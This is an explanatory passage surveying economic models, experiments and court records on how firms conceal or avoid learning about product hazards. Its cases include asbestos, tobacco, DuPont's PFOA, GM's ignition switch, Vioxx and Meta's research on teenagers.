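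Suppose each injury does $1,000 of harm and each provable claim costs the two sides $400 to settle. The firm can replace its process for $50 per customer, and the new process injures 10% of customers on average. With open settlements, 60% of victims can prove their cases, but with secret ones only 20% can. Including the average cost of settling, each injury then costs the firm and victim a combined $1,240 under openness and $1,080 under secrecy. The firm replaces its process if that would reduce the combined cost of injuries by more than $50 per customer. This means replacing it if the existing process injures more than 14.0% of customers under openness, or more than 14.6% under secrecy.

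The difference is small because informed customers deduct any uncompensated harm from what they will pay, which cancels out what the firm saves on damages through secrecy. Secrecy therefore changes only the amount spent on settling claims. This result depends on customers understanding how much secrecy reduces their chances of compensation. If they did not, the firm would keep the money it saved on damages and would have much less reason to replace a dangerous process.

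Secrecy also makes buyers suspicious. In the second round, a firm that has kept its process knows how safe the product is, while buyers can only infer it from the price. As in Daughety and Reinganum's model of prices as signals, a high price is convincing only if it reduces the firm's sales, so buyers purchase less often when the price is high.

Suppose buyers value the product at $1,500, victims bear $300 of the $400 settlement cost, a trial would cost both sides the same, and the firm can earn up to $500 a unit by using idle capacity elsewhere. The most dangerous product the firm would keep sells to everyone at about $1,374, while a perfectly safe one sells for $1,500 to only 88% of buyers. Because the safest products lose the most sales, the average safety of products sold falls even if secrecy does not weaken anyone's case.

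A firm might therefore pay an auditor to confirm that it never settles in secret. Daughety and Reinganum find that openness is worth paying for if secrecy barely weakens victims' cases, but that a firm may prefer secrecy if it weakens them a lot. Caps on damages make openness more attractive, because buyers then bear more of the loss and are more suspicious of a secretive firm. Yet few firms, if any, seemed to have committed to openness. Daughety and Reinganum thought most consumers were only beginning to notice how common secret settlements were, and buyers who don't know about the practice won't penalize firms for it.

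The problem is worse when bystanders cannot recover their losses, because they buy nothing from the firm and so have no price to renegotiate. The firm then keeps using dangerous processes for too long under either regime. Secrecy can still help bystanders, because suspicious customers buy fewer of the products that might hurt bystanders.

Defenders of secret settlements argue that confidentiality protects trade secrets and private information, discourages nuisance suits and helps the parties settle. A ban would also be hard to enforce. If courts merely stopped sealing documents, firms could write the same secrecy into private contracts, which judges oversee even less.

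Outsiders learn little from the fact that a settlement is secret. In an earlier model, Daughety and Reinganum (2002) found that the most culpable firms are not the only ones to pay for secrecy, because the sum an early victim demands for her silence is one that less culpable firms also accept. If only the most culpable firms paid, a confidential settlement would reveal as much as a recall.

### Getting dangerous products back

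A recall prevents harm only if owners respond. In 2000, the retailer Williams-Sonoma learned that a gas grill it had sold to nearly 1,000 customers might catch fire or explode. It traced the buyers through credit card records and offered each a $200 refund and a $50 gift certificate. Customers returned all but two of the grills. BernzOMatic had less success recalling a gas heater whose fumes had killed almost 40 people. It offered $250 for heaters that had sold for $35, but an estimated 7,000 of the 40,000 remained in use.

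Spier (2011), in *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, uses these cases to introduce a model of firms that buy back products they have sold. In the model, the firm is strictly liable and every victim is fully compensated, so the firm cannot avoid liability by hiding the cause of an injury. It can still buy back too few products, because owners know they will be compensated for injuries and keep using a dangerous product unless the firm pays them more than it is worth to them.

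Suppose owners value the product at anything from $100 to $300, spread evenly, and the firm learns that each unit will do $200 of harm on average. Half of owners value it at less than $200 and should stop using it. If the firm offered $200 to buy back each unit, all of them would accept, but the firm would save nothing, because it would pay as much for each unit as it expected to pay in damages. Its most profitable offer is $150, which only a quarter of owners accept.

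This buyback saves the firm $12.50 per owner, before the cost of contacting people. Society gains $18.75, and would gain $25 if everyone who should stop did so. If finding and writing to owners costs $15 each, the firm will not offer the buyback, even though it would be worth more than that to society, because the firm does not count the benefit to owners who would have accepted less than $150.

Spier finds that a negligence rule can solve the problem. Under a post-sale duty to warn, the firm is liable only if it fails to give a warning that would have been worth its cost. Once warned, owners bear the risk themselves, so they stop using the product if the danger exceeds its value to them. But this depends on what Spier calls "heroic assumptions" that the court knows how great the risk was, how much owners valued the product and what it would have cost to reach them.

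The chance to act later can also reduce a firm's effort to design a safe product. Buyers who can see how much a firm invests in safety pay a large premium for a safer design if nobody will warn them later. The premium is smaller under strict liability and smallest under the duty to warn. Spier still ranks the duty to warn as best for society, followed by strict liability and then no liability, because warnings and buybacks prevent enough harm to make up for the less careful design.

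Hua (2011), in *Product Recall and Liability*, considers whether a firm should stay liable when an owner ignores a recall and gets hurt. Hua finds that a firm that stays fully liable may recall products too rarely or compensate owners too little for the trouble of returning them. If a recall ends the firm's liability, more owners return the product, but having to handle more returns can discourage the firm from issuing a recall. Hua concludes that ending liability may or may not lead to more recalls or make society better off, and also considers reducing the firm's liability only in part.

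Neither Spier's model nor Ben-Shahar's includes the effect of a recall on later sales. Spier notes a 1991 model by Welling in which firms expect to be in business for a long time and recall products to build a reputation for honesty. Such a firm might accept some of the lawsuits that the firm in Ben-Shahar's model avoids.

### Secret tests and leaks

A firm may be able to withdraw a product without saying why. In Ben-Shahar's model, a public recall increases the number of claims over past harm. A quiet withdrawal, however, can reduce that number. Lee finds that a strictly liable seller may therefore test too much in secret when a product's risks were unknowable at first.

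Suppose a product has already caused $6m of harm to early buyers, and continued sales would cause enough further injuries to raise the chance that the harm is traced to the product from 20% to 60%. If the firm tests in secret and quietly withdraws the product, the chance stays at 20%. The firm saves $2.4m in expected damages for past harm, plus whatever it saves by preventing more. Society gains from the prevention, but the $2.4m is only money that victims fail to collect. A firm that counts the $2.4m as a benefit of testing may spend more on testing than the information is worth to society.

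The risk of a leak can discourage testing. Suppose that without a test, the chance of past harm being traced to a firm is 20%. If the firm tests and gets a bad result, there is a 30% chance that the result leaks and raises the chance of tracing to 90%. A bad result then increases the firm's expected payment for the past harm from $1.2m to about $2.5m, which the firm can avoid by not testing. Protecting whistleblowers can therefore expose bad findings but also give firms a reason not to test.

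Damages equal to the harm cannot correct these distortions. Lee finds that damages would have to be punitive and vary with the circumstances, or the law could instead give firms immunity for unknowable harm. Immunity is the simpler rule, and it can restore the right incentive to test because a firm then gains nothing by hiding its early victims and loses nothing if a leak identifies them. But those victims would go uncompensated, and courts would have to distinguish unknowable harm from harm that the firm had chosen not to discover.

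### Leaving the investigation to the regulator

Regulators can look for hazards too, and their efforts affect whether firms do. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) cites OpenAI, which promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on long-term risks, did not deliver it and later disbanded the team. In the paper's model, a firm divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its harm, so each investigation makes development less likely to succeed. The regulator can investigate only after launch. If someone has established the harm, the regulator can fine the firm or ban the product. Without such proof it cannot fine the firm, though the law may let it ban the product as a precaution.

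They ask which rules would lead the regulator to make the right decisions for society, and find that the firm does not investigate under any of them. Suppose a product would earn the firm $10m, give consumers $10m of benefit, and be equally likely to do $4m or $30m of harm. The average harm is $17m, less than the total benefit of $20m, so an efficient regulator allows the product if nobody knows which harm it will do. The firm has nothing to gain from finding out, because proof of the lower harm could only bring a fine and proof of the higher harm would bring a ban.

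If the worse outcome were $50m of harm, the average would be $27m and the regulator would ban the product without further evidence. The firm could now prevent the ban by proving that the harm was only $4m. But the regulator in this model counts consumers' gains and ignores profits. It would count only $6m of the $16m that society would gain from allowing the safer product, so it would investigate too little. A $10m fine, paid to consumers, would make the regulator count the full $16m, but it would also take all of the firm's profit and leave the firm no reason to investigate.

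A smaller fine of $3m would leave the firm $7m if it proved the lower harm, which might induce it to investigate. The regulator would then count only $9m of the $16m gain and investigate too little. Figueroa and colleagues conclude that the law can sometimes induce the firm to investigate the right amount, but only if the regulator makes worse decisions. If the average harm is smaller than consumers' benefit, the law can't induce this at all, because the regulator would allow an untested product anyway.

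In their simulations, the firm would ideally devote between 34% and 50% of its resources to investigation. When the average harm is up to about three-quarters of the product's total benefit, the firm does no investigation even under the best available rules. When the harm is just over four-fifths of the benefit, it becomes worthwhile to threaten precautionary bans and hold fines below the firm's profit. The firm then devotes 38% of its resources to investigation, compared with an ideal of 43%.

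Competition makes each firm investigate less, because a firm that spends resources on safety may lose the market. If winning depends heavily on luck, the chance that at least one of two competitors discovers the harm may still be higher than a monopolist's chance. In one simulation, the chances are 52% with two competitors and 47.5% with a monopolist. If luck matters little, neither competitor investigates.

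These results assume that the firm cannot easily modify its product. Figueroa and colleagues' examples include asbestos, lead paint and social media platforms. If a firm could use its findings to make a cheap repair, it would have another reason to investigate. The model also assumes that every finding becomes public as soon as the firm obtains it. If firms could hide bad results, regulators would be more suspicious of firms that reported nothing, and Figueroa and colleagues think this could lead firms to investigate either more or less.

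## Experiments on silence, deliberate ignorance and jurors

How much a firm gains from silence depends partly on how buyers and courts respond. Most of the models assume that buyers draw the right conclusion when a firm says nothing, that managers investigate a hazard only if doing so pays, and that courts apply the liability rule as written. Experimenters have tested these assumptions by having ordinary people act as sellers, buyers and jurors.

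### Reading silence as bad news

Economists test unravelling with a two-player game. The sender sees a number and can show it to the receiver or say nothing, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher one.

Suppose the number is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. A receiver who infers nothing from silence guesses the average, 3. The sender then does best to hide a 1 or a 2, so the hidden numbers average only 1.5. A receiver who follows the logic of unravelling guesses 1, so the sender gains nothing by hiding any number.

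Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple sender-receiver game and asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Their guesses followed from their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged the silent senders rather than guessed carelessly.

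In another experiment, receivers were about equally naive whether or not they could consult other people, and whether the game concerned hygiene ratings or abstract numbers. Unravelling was incomplete in every version, partly because of how the senders behaved.

Naive buyers make concealment more profitable. In the earlier example of Polinsky and Shavell's model, where half of firms test, buyers who reason correctly expect about $2.67 of harm from a silent firm. Naive buyers, who infer nothing from silence, would expect the average harm, $2. A firm hiding $4 of harm could then charge $4 instead of $3.67 and earn $1.60 per potential buyer instead of $1.34. Half of its customers would have been better off without the product, compared with just over a third if buyers reason correctly. The value of testing would also fall, from $0.58 to $0.45, because buyers would no longer penalise a firm that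 had not tested.

Buyers are likely to stay naive about a seller's silence when harms are slow or hard to trace, because they get little useful feedback. Someone who buys a closed box of apples can count them at home and learn what a blank label means, but a buyer of asbestos insulation in 1941 might have waited decades for the same lesson, and might never have connected an illness with the seller's silence. Liability also deters these harms least.

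In one respect the game makes unravelling easier than most markets do, because the receiver knows that the sender has seen the number. But in real markets a rival, a journalist or an insurer may point out to buyers what a firm has failed to publish, and some buyers are companies with their own safety staff. Laboratory players are probably more like shoppers than like these professionals.

### Choosing not to know

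A manager with a conscience might fix the $4m hazard even though silence would save the firm $0.2m, but she would first have to find out about it. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people use ignorance as an excuse to behave selfishly.

In their experiment, one player chose between option A, which paid her $6, and option B, which paid her $5. A second player had no say. In the baseline version, the chooser knew that the second player would get $1 under A and $5 under B, so choosing B would cost her $1 and give the second player $4 more. In this version, 74% of choosers picked B.

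In the other version, the second player's payments had an even chance of being reversed, which would make A better for both players. The chooser could click a button to find out for free. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report that 44% did not click. (They are not the Grossman who wrote about warranties or the Hua who wrote about recalls.) When the two players' interests conflicted, only 37% of choosers picked B. The comparison implies that about 37 in every 100 people would give up the dollar if told the facts, but keep it if they can avoid learning them. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves.

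Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment with the same main title, suspected that having to click a button might explain the result. Clicking took a little effort and delayed payment, and people tend to judge a harmful omission less harshly than a harmful act. So they required student choosers at Emory University to open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the other player's payments. The experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Still, 53% of choosers opened the folder that did not reveal the payments, and all of them then took the $6. Where interests conflicted, 22% chose the generous option, compared with 78% in the baseline.

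However, the sample was very small. About half of the 54 students were passive recipients, and the two percentages correspond to two out of nine choosers in one group and seven out of nine in the other. Larson and Capra's p-value of 0.028 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057.

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) gives firmer figures by pooling experiments with 6,531 participants. It found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. That drop is substantial, but less than half the 37 points that Dana and colleagues found.

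The share who stay ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%, with a median of 44%, in the 14 published studies from that meta-analysis for which Grossman and Hua obtained figures. In another experiment with a design close to the original, 78% of choosers looked, and having the option to stay ignorant did not significantly change how selfishly they behaved. Small changes in presentation can have large effects. In one study, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when they saw the information unless they opted out. Grossman and Hua also caution that some people who fail to look are inattentive rather than seeking an excuse.

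If managers behave this way, the economic models leave out a reason not to investigate. Under pure strict liability, ignorance saves the firm nothing, but a manager who would feel bound to fix a hazard may still prefer not to order the study that would reveal it. The same evidence suggests that requiring a test could reduce harm even where victims are unlikely to trace their injuries to their cause, since many people will make a small sacrifice once they know that someone else would otherwise suffer.

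It is hard to say whether firms would avoid information more or less than the participants in these experiments, who were mostly students. A recall costs far more than a dollar, and managers may lose their jobs over it. But safety engineers are paid to look for hazards and may object if a superior cancels a study. Companies also divide decisions among many people, which could make ignorance easier to excuse. Participants in Dana and colleagues' game were also less generous in versions that blurred responsibility for the outcome.

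Ignorance can also reduce how much other people blame someone, as it did in an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber that Grossman and Hua cite. A firm deciding whether to study a hazard has to consider whether a jury would be as lenient.

### Punishing a company for its analysis

In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8bn in punitive damages against General Motors after a car fire, partly because the company had calculated the cost of burn injuries and of design changes that might prevent them. In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), Viscusi asked whether jurors punish companies for making such calculations, even sound ones.

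He gave 489 people eligible for jury service different versions of a case about fatal vehicle accidents. In the main versions, the company could have prevented ten expected deaths by redesigning the electrical system for $40m, or $400 per vehicle, but did so only after the case. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then said whether they would award any and how much.

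The versions differed in how the company had reached its decision. In one, it had made no calculation and thought that any risk was insignificant. In another, it had weighed the cost of the redesign against the expected deaths, valuing each life at $800,000, the amount of the court award. In a third, it had made the same comparison but valued each life at $3m, the figure the US road safety regulator used at the time. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) summarises the results of this experiment and of a sequel with 206 people. One version in the sequel included a staff engineer's analysis that the company said it had never used.

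| What the company did | Participants favouring punitive damages | Median punitive award | Total cost if all ten deaths led to this award |
|---|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1m | $18m |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5m | $43m |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3m | No lower | $10m | $108m |
| Engineer's analysis, not used | 89% | $3m | $38m |

The last column illustrates how such verdicts could affect a firm that expects every death to be traced to it. It adds the $800,000 in compensation to each median award and multiplies the sum by ten. If the firm never analyses the risk, it expects to pay $18m and leaves the design alone. If it does the analysis as the regulator would, it faces $108m in damages and would rather spend $40m on the redesign. Punishing the analysis therefore encourages a firm that has already done one to fix the product, but a firm that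 has not done one expects to save $22m by avoiding it.

With a tracing probability of 20%, the firm would not redesign the product in either case. It would expect to pay $3.6m without the analysis and $21.6m with it, so it would still save $18m by skipping the analysis. Poggi and Strulovici's scheme gives a discount to firms that investigate thoroughly, so it would need courts to do the opposite of what these participants did.

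Viscusi suggests that the $3m figure served as an anchor, which participants felt they had to exceed to make the company take safety more seriously. The cost of the redesign seems to have mattered little. In a version with no company analysis, where saving each life would have cost $1m instead of $4m, 92% favoured punitive damages, and the median award was again $1m. In *Punitive Damages* (2002), Viscusi found that awards varied with how the company's analysis was presented, but that mock jurors did not follow instructions meant to make their awards economically efficient.

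It is less clear whether the participants were wrong to punish the company. At $3m per life, preventing ten deaths was worth $30m, less than the $40m redesign, so the company would pass Learned Hand's test. But Viscusi reports that estimates in the economics literature at about that time were around $7m per life. At that value, preventing the deaths was worth $70m, and the company should have paid for the redesign. This would help to justify holding the company liable, though it would not explain why awards rose when the company used a higher value of life.

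The companies also differed in what they knew. The one without an analysis believed the risk was insignificant, while those that acted on an analysis had gone ahead after weighing expected deaths against money. Participants may have been punishing that knowledge rather than the act of studying the risk. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist MacCoun doubts that the difference in punishment comes from hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, because the accident happened in every version. He thinks a conflict between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of blame may be part of the explanation.

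Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, makes a related objection to a book that reprints Viscusi's study. The book judges jurors mainly by whether their awards would deter the right amount of risk, and ignores retribution, which is also an aim of punitive damages. Feigenson notes that ExxonMobil partly funded the research but does not discount it for that reason. He accepts that jurors' decisions do differ from the book's standards, but argues that the book sometimes slants its account of the differences.

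The main limitation for questions about disclosure is that Viscusi varied what the company had calculated but not what it had told its customers. Jurors might be more lenient towards a company that published its analysis and let buyers decide, or they might treat the publication as a confession. His results suggest that a written analysis can be dangerous for a company that decides against a fix, but they do not show whether disclosing the analysis would reduce that danger.

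Real trials also differ from Viscusi's short questionnaire, which participants answered alone, because jurors hear both sides at length and decide together. MacCoun argues that simulations can establish that a bias exists but not how large it is in actual trials, and he cites evidence that groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals. However, deliberation may not make juries more lenient. In the same book, Feigenson describes mock-jury experiments in which it made punitive awards larger and more variable.

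Judges might treat a company's analysis more favourably than jurors would. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than mock jurors and were less inclined to consider every risk above zero unacceptable. MacCoun is less confident that judges do better, because at least two other studies found hindsight bias among judges, and comparisons with individual jurors ignore any benefit of deliberation.

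## Court records of firms that knew of a hazard

Viscusi's participants judged an invented company. In a real lawsuit, the injured side can demand a company's letters, test results and emails through a process called discovery. Prosecutors and official inquiries have similar powers. For a few products, these records are complete enough to compare what a firm knew with what it did.

### Decades of silence

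In 1935, the editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* asked manufacturers to let her write about asbestosis, the lung scarring that asbestos dust causes. Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", and the lawyer agreed. British factory inspectors had already published a study of asbestosis in 1930, but few of the people who handled asbestos read British factory reports.

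From 1936, several of the companies funded animal experiments by Leroy Gardner at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on condition that they owned the results and decided what to publish. In 1943, Gardner reported tumours in nine of 11 mice that had inhaled asbestos. He thought the experiment was too poorly controlled to settle anything and looked for money to repeat it, but he died in 1946. Lilienfeld (1991) recounts in *The Silence* how the sponsors had the references to cancer removed before the laboratory published its results in 1951. Meanwhile, Johns-Manville's doctor, Kenneth Smith, had found signs of asbestosis on the X-rays of men who were not yet disabled, and advised the company not to tell them.

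Johns-Manville first put a warning on its insulation in 1964. In 1973, in *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker. The court relied on published science and noted evidence that none of the manufacturers had ever tested how their products affected insulation workers. Simpson's letters came to light only in 1977, in a later case. In August 1982, facing about 16,500 lawsuits, Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy. RAND, a research institute, estimated that about 730,000 Americans had filed claims for asbestos injuries by the end of 2002, costing companies and insurers about $70bn.

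These sums were a weaker deterrent than their size suggests because they came so late. At 5% interest, a dollar paid in 1982 is worth only about ten cents in 1935. For the executives who wrote the letters, certain liability 47 years later was therefore equivalent to about a 10% chance of paying immediately, and they could expect to retire before it came due. The simple models leave out this delay, which reduces deterrence in the same way as a low tracing probability.

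Cigarette companies kept quiet about the hazards of smoking and also publicly disputed them. In January 1954, soon after researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar, the main American manufacturers placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that disputed the evidence and promised independent research. Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote privately in 1963 that the firm was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

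Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, use the history of tobacco, drugs and chemicals to describe four things a firm can do with evidence of risk. It can influence which studies take place, control who sees them, influence how much people trust them, and avoid acknowledging the risk. They argue that AI developers may have reasons to do the same. The tobacco companies did all four. In 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had deceived the public for about fifty years, and that their lawyers had steered research and hidden it by misusing legal privilege.

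The tobacco companies' deception cost them little for decades. Smokers brought more than 800 claims between 1954 and 1994, and the industry paid no damages on any of them. In 1998, the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206bn over 25 years, but the two largest promptly raised their prices by 45 cents a pack, so smokers bore much of the cost. An appeals court had already ruled that Judge Kessler could not make the companies give up their past profits, so she ordered them to publish corrections instead.

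DuPont made Teflon at a plant in West Virginia using PFOA, one of a family of synthetic chemicals called PFAS that break down extremely slowly. In 1981, its supplier, 3M, reported eye defects in the fetuses of rats given the chemical. In response, DuPont moved women out of the Teflon unit and tested the blood of pregnant employees, though later studies did not confirm the rat findings. The company learned that PFOA crosses the placenta, and that two of seven babies had defects of the eye or face. By 1984, its staff had also found PFOA in the tap water of nearby towns. DuPont told neither the neighbours nor the Environmental Protection Agency, which obtained a $16.5m settlement in 2005 over the withheld information.

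Shapira and Zingales (2017), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used documents from the lawsuits to examine why DuPont kept polluting. They rule out ignorance, bad luck and poor corporate governance. They conclude that polluting was the best choice for DuPont at the time, given a reasonable estimate of the chance of getting caught, although it did great harm to society and eventually cost the company around $1bn. DuPont made the same choice as the firm with the $4m hazard, which saves money on average by staying silent but sometimes loses heavily. The study is the clearest documentary support for the economic models, though its conclusion depends on what chance of detection one considers reasonable.

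### A fix that took ten years

In 2002, a General Motors engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine of a moving car and disable the airbags. Drivers complained of stalling from 2004. GM's engineers classed the fault as an inconvenience because they had not understood that the airbags would fail too. In 2005, they rejected several fixes, saying that none was an "acceptable business case", and the company told dealers to suggest lighter key rings.

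DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch for new cars in 2006 but left the part number unchanged. GM did not tell owners of the older cars, and its own investigators could not work out why later models crashed less often. An engineer working for the parents of Brooke Melton, a nurse who died in a crash in 2010, compared an old switch with a new one and found the difference. GM settled with the Meltons confidentially in September 2013. In February 2014 it announced a recall, which grew to 2.6 million cars.

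Anton Valukas, a former prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, found no evidence that any employee had explicitly traded safety against cost, but he described committees that passed the problem around for years without taking responsibility for it. Some employees told him that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. His findings call for some caution because his firm had worked for GM before, but the prosecutors' account is consistent with his for the early years. This evidence suggests that GM failed for most of a decade to identify the defect. In 2015, GM admitted to prosecutors that it had known of the deadly defect since about spring 2012 and had concealed it until February 2014, and it paid a $900m penalty.

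The case also gives a rare indication of how few victims trace a harm to its cause without help. GM at first linked 13 deaths to the switch. It then set up a compensation fund whose administrator invited claims from anyone and accepted those for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, at a cost of about $594m. Some of the difference may come from the fund's standard of proof, which was looser than a court's.

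### Vioxx and the meaning of a trial result

The case of Merck's painkiller Vioxx is harder to classify because people still disagree about what the company knew. In 2000, a trial with about 8,000 arthritis patients found roughly five times as many heart attacks among those taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck announced the result but attributed it to naproxen, which it said protected the heart. Its head of research, Edward Scolnick, wrote privately to colleagues that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there". Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found that it roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes.

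Part of the dispute is about three heart attacks in Vioxx patients that the published report of the first trial left out. The editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* objected in 2005, and the researchers replied that the three had occurred after a cut-off date they had fixed in advance. The larger question is whether Merck believed its own explanation. An inquiry commissioned by Merck's board cleared the executives in 2006. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) found that by April 2001, Merck's internal analyses of two trials in patients with dementia or memory loss showed more deaths on Vioxx, and that the company did not promptly pass these analyses to regulators. Merck rejected this account. Psaty and Kronmal had worked as consultants for the plaintiffs, so they, like the board's investigators, had ties to one side.

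The naproxen theory was defensible in 2000, since the trial had no placebo group that could have tested it. But Merck had far more to gain than its patients did from accepting the theory without proof. Unravelling does not protect patients in this case, because it depends on buyers being suspicious of results that a firm withholds. Merck published this result, along with a reassuring interpretation that few doctors could check.

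Ben-Shahar's model predicts that recalls lead to lawsuits, and about 27,000 followed Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx. Merck won most of the cases that went to trial and settled nearly all the rest in 2007 for $4.85bn, about twice Vioxx's sales in 2003.

### Why Tylenol was an easier case

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary McNeil made the drug, told the public to stop taking it. Within a week of the first deaths, the company recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide, which cost more than $100m. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from around 35% to below 10%, but the brand regained most of the lost share within a year, after the company introduced tamper-resistant packaging.

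Business schools have taught the recall as a model of candour ever since, and it was quick and expensive. But the company had much less to lose by it than the firms in the other cases. Investigators believed that the poisoner had tampered with the bottles after they left the factory, so a recall confessed nothing about how Johnson & Johnson made its drugs. There was no large group of earlier victims who might learn from the recall what had hurt them. And officials in Chicago had already identified the capsules and warned the public, so the company could not have kept the hazard secret. In the terms of the $4m example, there was almost no past harm and tracing was nearly certain, and a firm in that position fixes the problem even if it cares only about money. (The victims' families did sue, arguing that the company should have made the capsules harder to tamper with, and it settled in 1991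 for an undisclosed sum.)

McNeil behaved differently when the fault was its own. In late 2008, it discovered that some packs of its painkiller Motrin did not dissolve properly. In 2009, it hired contractors to buy up the packs from shops and told them to act like ordinary customers. The episode came to wide attention only when a congressional committee investigated in 2010. The contrast suggests that the company's character explains less of its conduct in 1982 than the popular account implies, although a weak painkiller is a much smaller hazard than cyanide.

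### Choosing ignorance

All these firms had found something, or at least received complaints. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner 1997) is about manufacturers that never test. Someone who blames a chemical for her cancer must bring research showing that the chemical can cause it. The manufacturer is best able to do this research. If it does none, probably nobody else will, and her claim fails. If it does the research and finds a danger, it gives her lawyers the evidence they need. Courts don't reliably protect even a manufacturer whose testing is exemplary, so a good testing programme may only add to its legal troubles.

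In Shavell's analysis, strict liability removes the advantage of not knowing, because the chance that a firm pays damages does not depend on whether it has studied the hazard. In Wagner's account, a study makes the firm more likely to pay, so the firm can benefit from not doing one even under strict liability. Suppose a firm has already caused $6m of harm, and its victims have a 5% chance of proving their case without a study and a 50% chance with one. The study raises the firm's expected damages from $0.3m to $3m, even if the firm repairs the product on the day it gets the results.

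Wagner limits her argument to diseases that take years to appear and have many possible causes. When an injury is immediate, or a disease is so rare that it points to a single substance, victims often don't need the manufacturer's research. There are also some questions that no firm can answer. Wagner cites a calculation that it would take six million rodents to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. She wants courts to hold manufacturers responsible only for questions that a reasonable amount of testing would settle.

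As evidence, Wagner points out that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals on the market. Her theory predicts such a gap, but the figure does not isolate the effect of liability. Testing costs money and buyers seldom reward it, so a firm with no fear of lawsuits might skip it too. Wagner also blames weak markets and weak regulation.

DuPont's neighbours in West Virginia sued the company in 2001, and as part of the settlement DuPont paid for research they lacked on the health effects of PFOA. A panel of three epidemiologists gathered data on about 69,000 people and by 2012 had reported probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. Under the settlement, DuPont could not dispute those links when people with the diseases sued. In 2017, DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, paid $671m to settle about 3,550 claims.

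Firms can also stop research they have already begun. In the early 1980s, Victor DeNoble, a scientist at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine. The company made him withdraw a paper on the subject in 1983, the same year that a smoker, Rose Cipollone, and her husband brought a major lawsuit against the industry. Philip Morris closed his laboratory in 1984.

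### Meta's research on teenagers

*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, lists some results of research on young users by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. An internal presentation in August 2022 reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use, and that 7.4% used it late enough at night to lose sleep. In 2019, staff had found that teenagers made up 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sexual purposes. At a later trial, a former Meta employee testified that internal studies found much higher rates of harmful experiences among young users than the company acknowledged, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026).

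Four sets of messages between researchers are also evidence that Meta's lawyers tried to limit this research. The messages were written between November 2022 and July 2023, when the company already faced a large group of federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court describes them in her October 2025 *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two sets, researchers passed on legal advice to remove material showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign a study of harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

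Conversations between a company and its lawyers are normally confidential, but not if the client is seeking help with a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. Judge Williams applied this exception and ordered Meta to hand over the messages. She found only probable cause, and said she was not deciding whether Meta had done anything wrong. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports Meta's reply that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

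Two Californian courts considered the same messages in January 2026 and reached the opposite conclusion. The federal court reasoned that Meta had destroyed nothing, because it still had the versions of the documents from before the lawyers' advice, and that in two of the four cases it had not made the proposed changes (Berman, *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, 2026). The court kept the advice confidential but told Meta to produce the earlier versions, which would let the plaintiffs see what had changed. In July, the District of Columbia's highest court declined to overturn Williams's order. Its decision is not an endorsement, because the court said it would intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion (MLex, *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential*, 2026).

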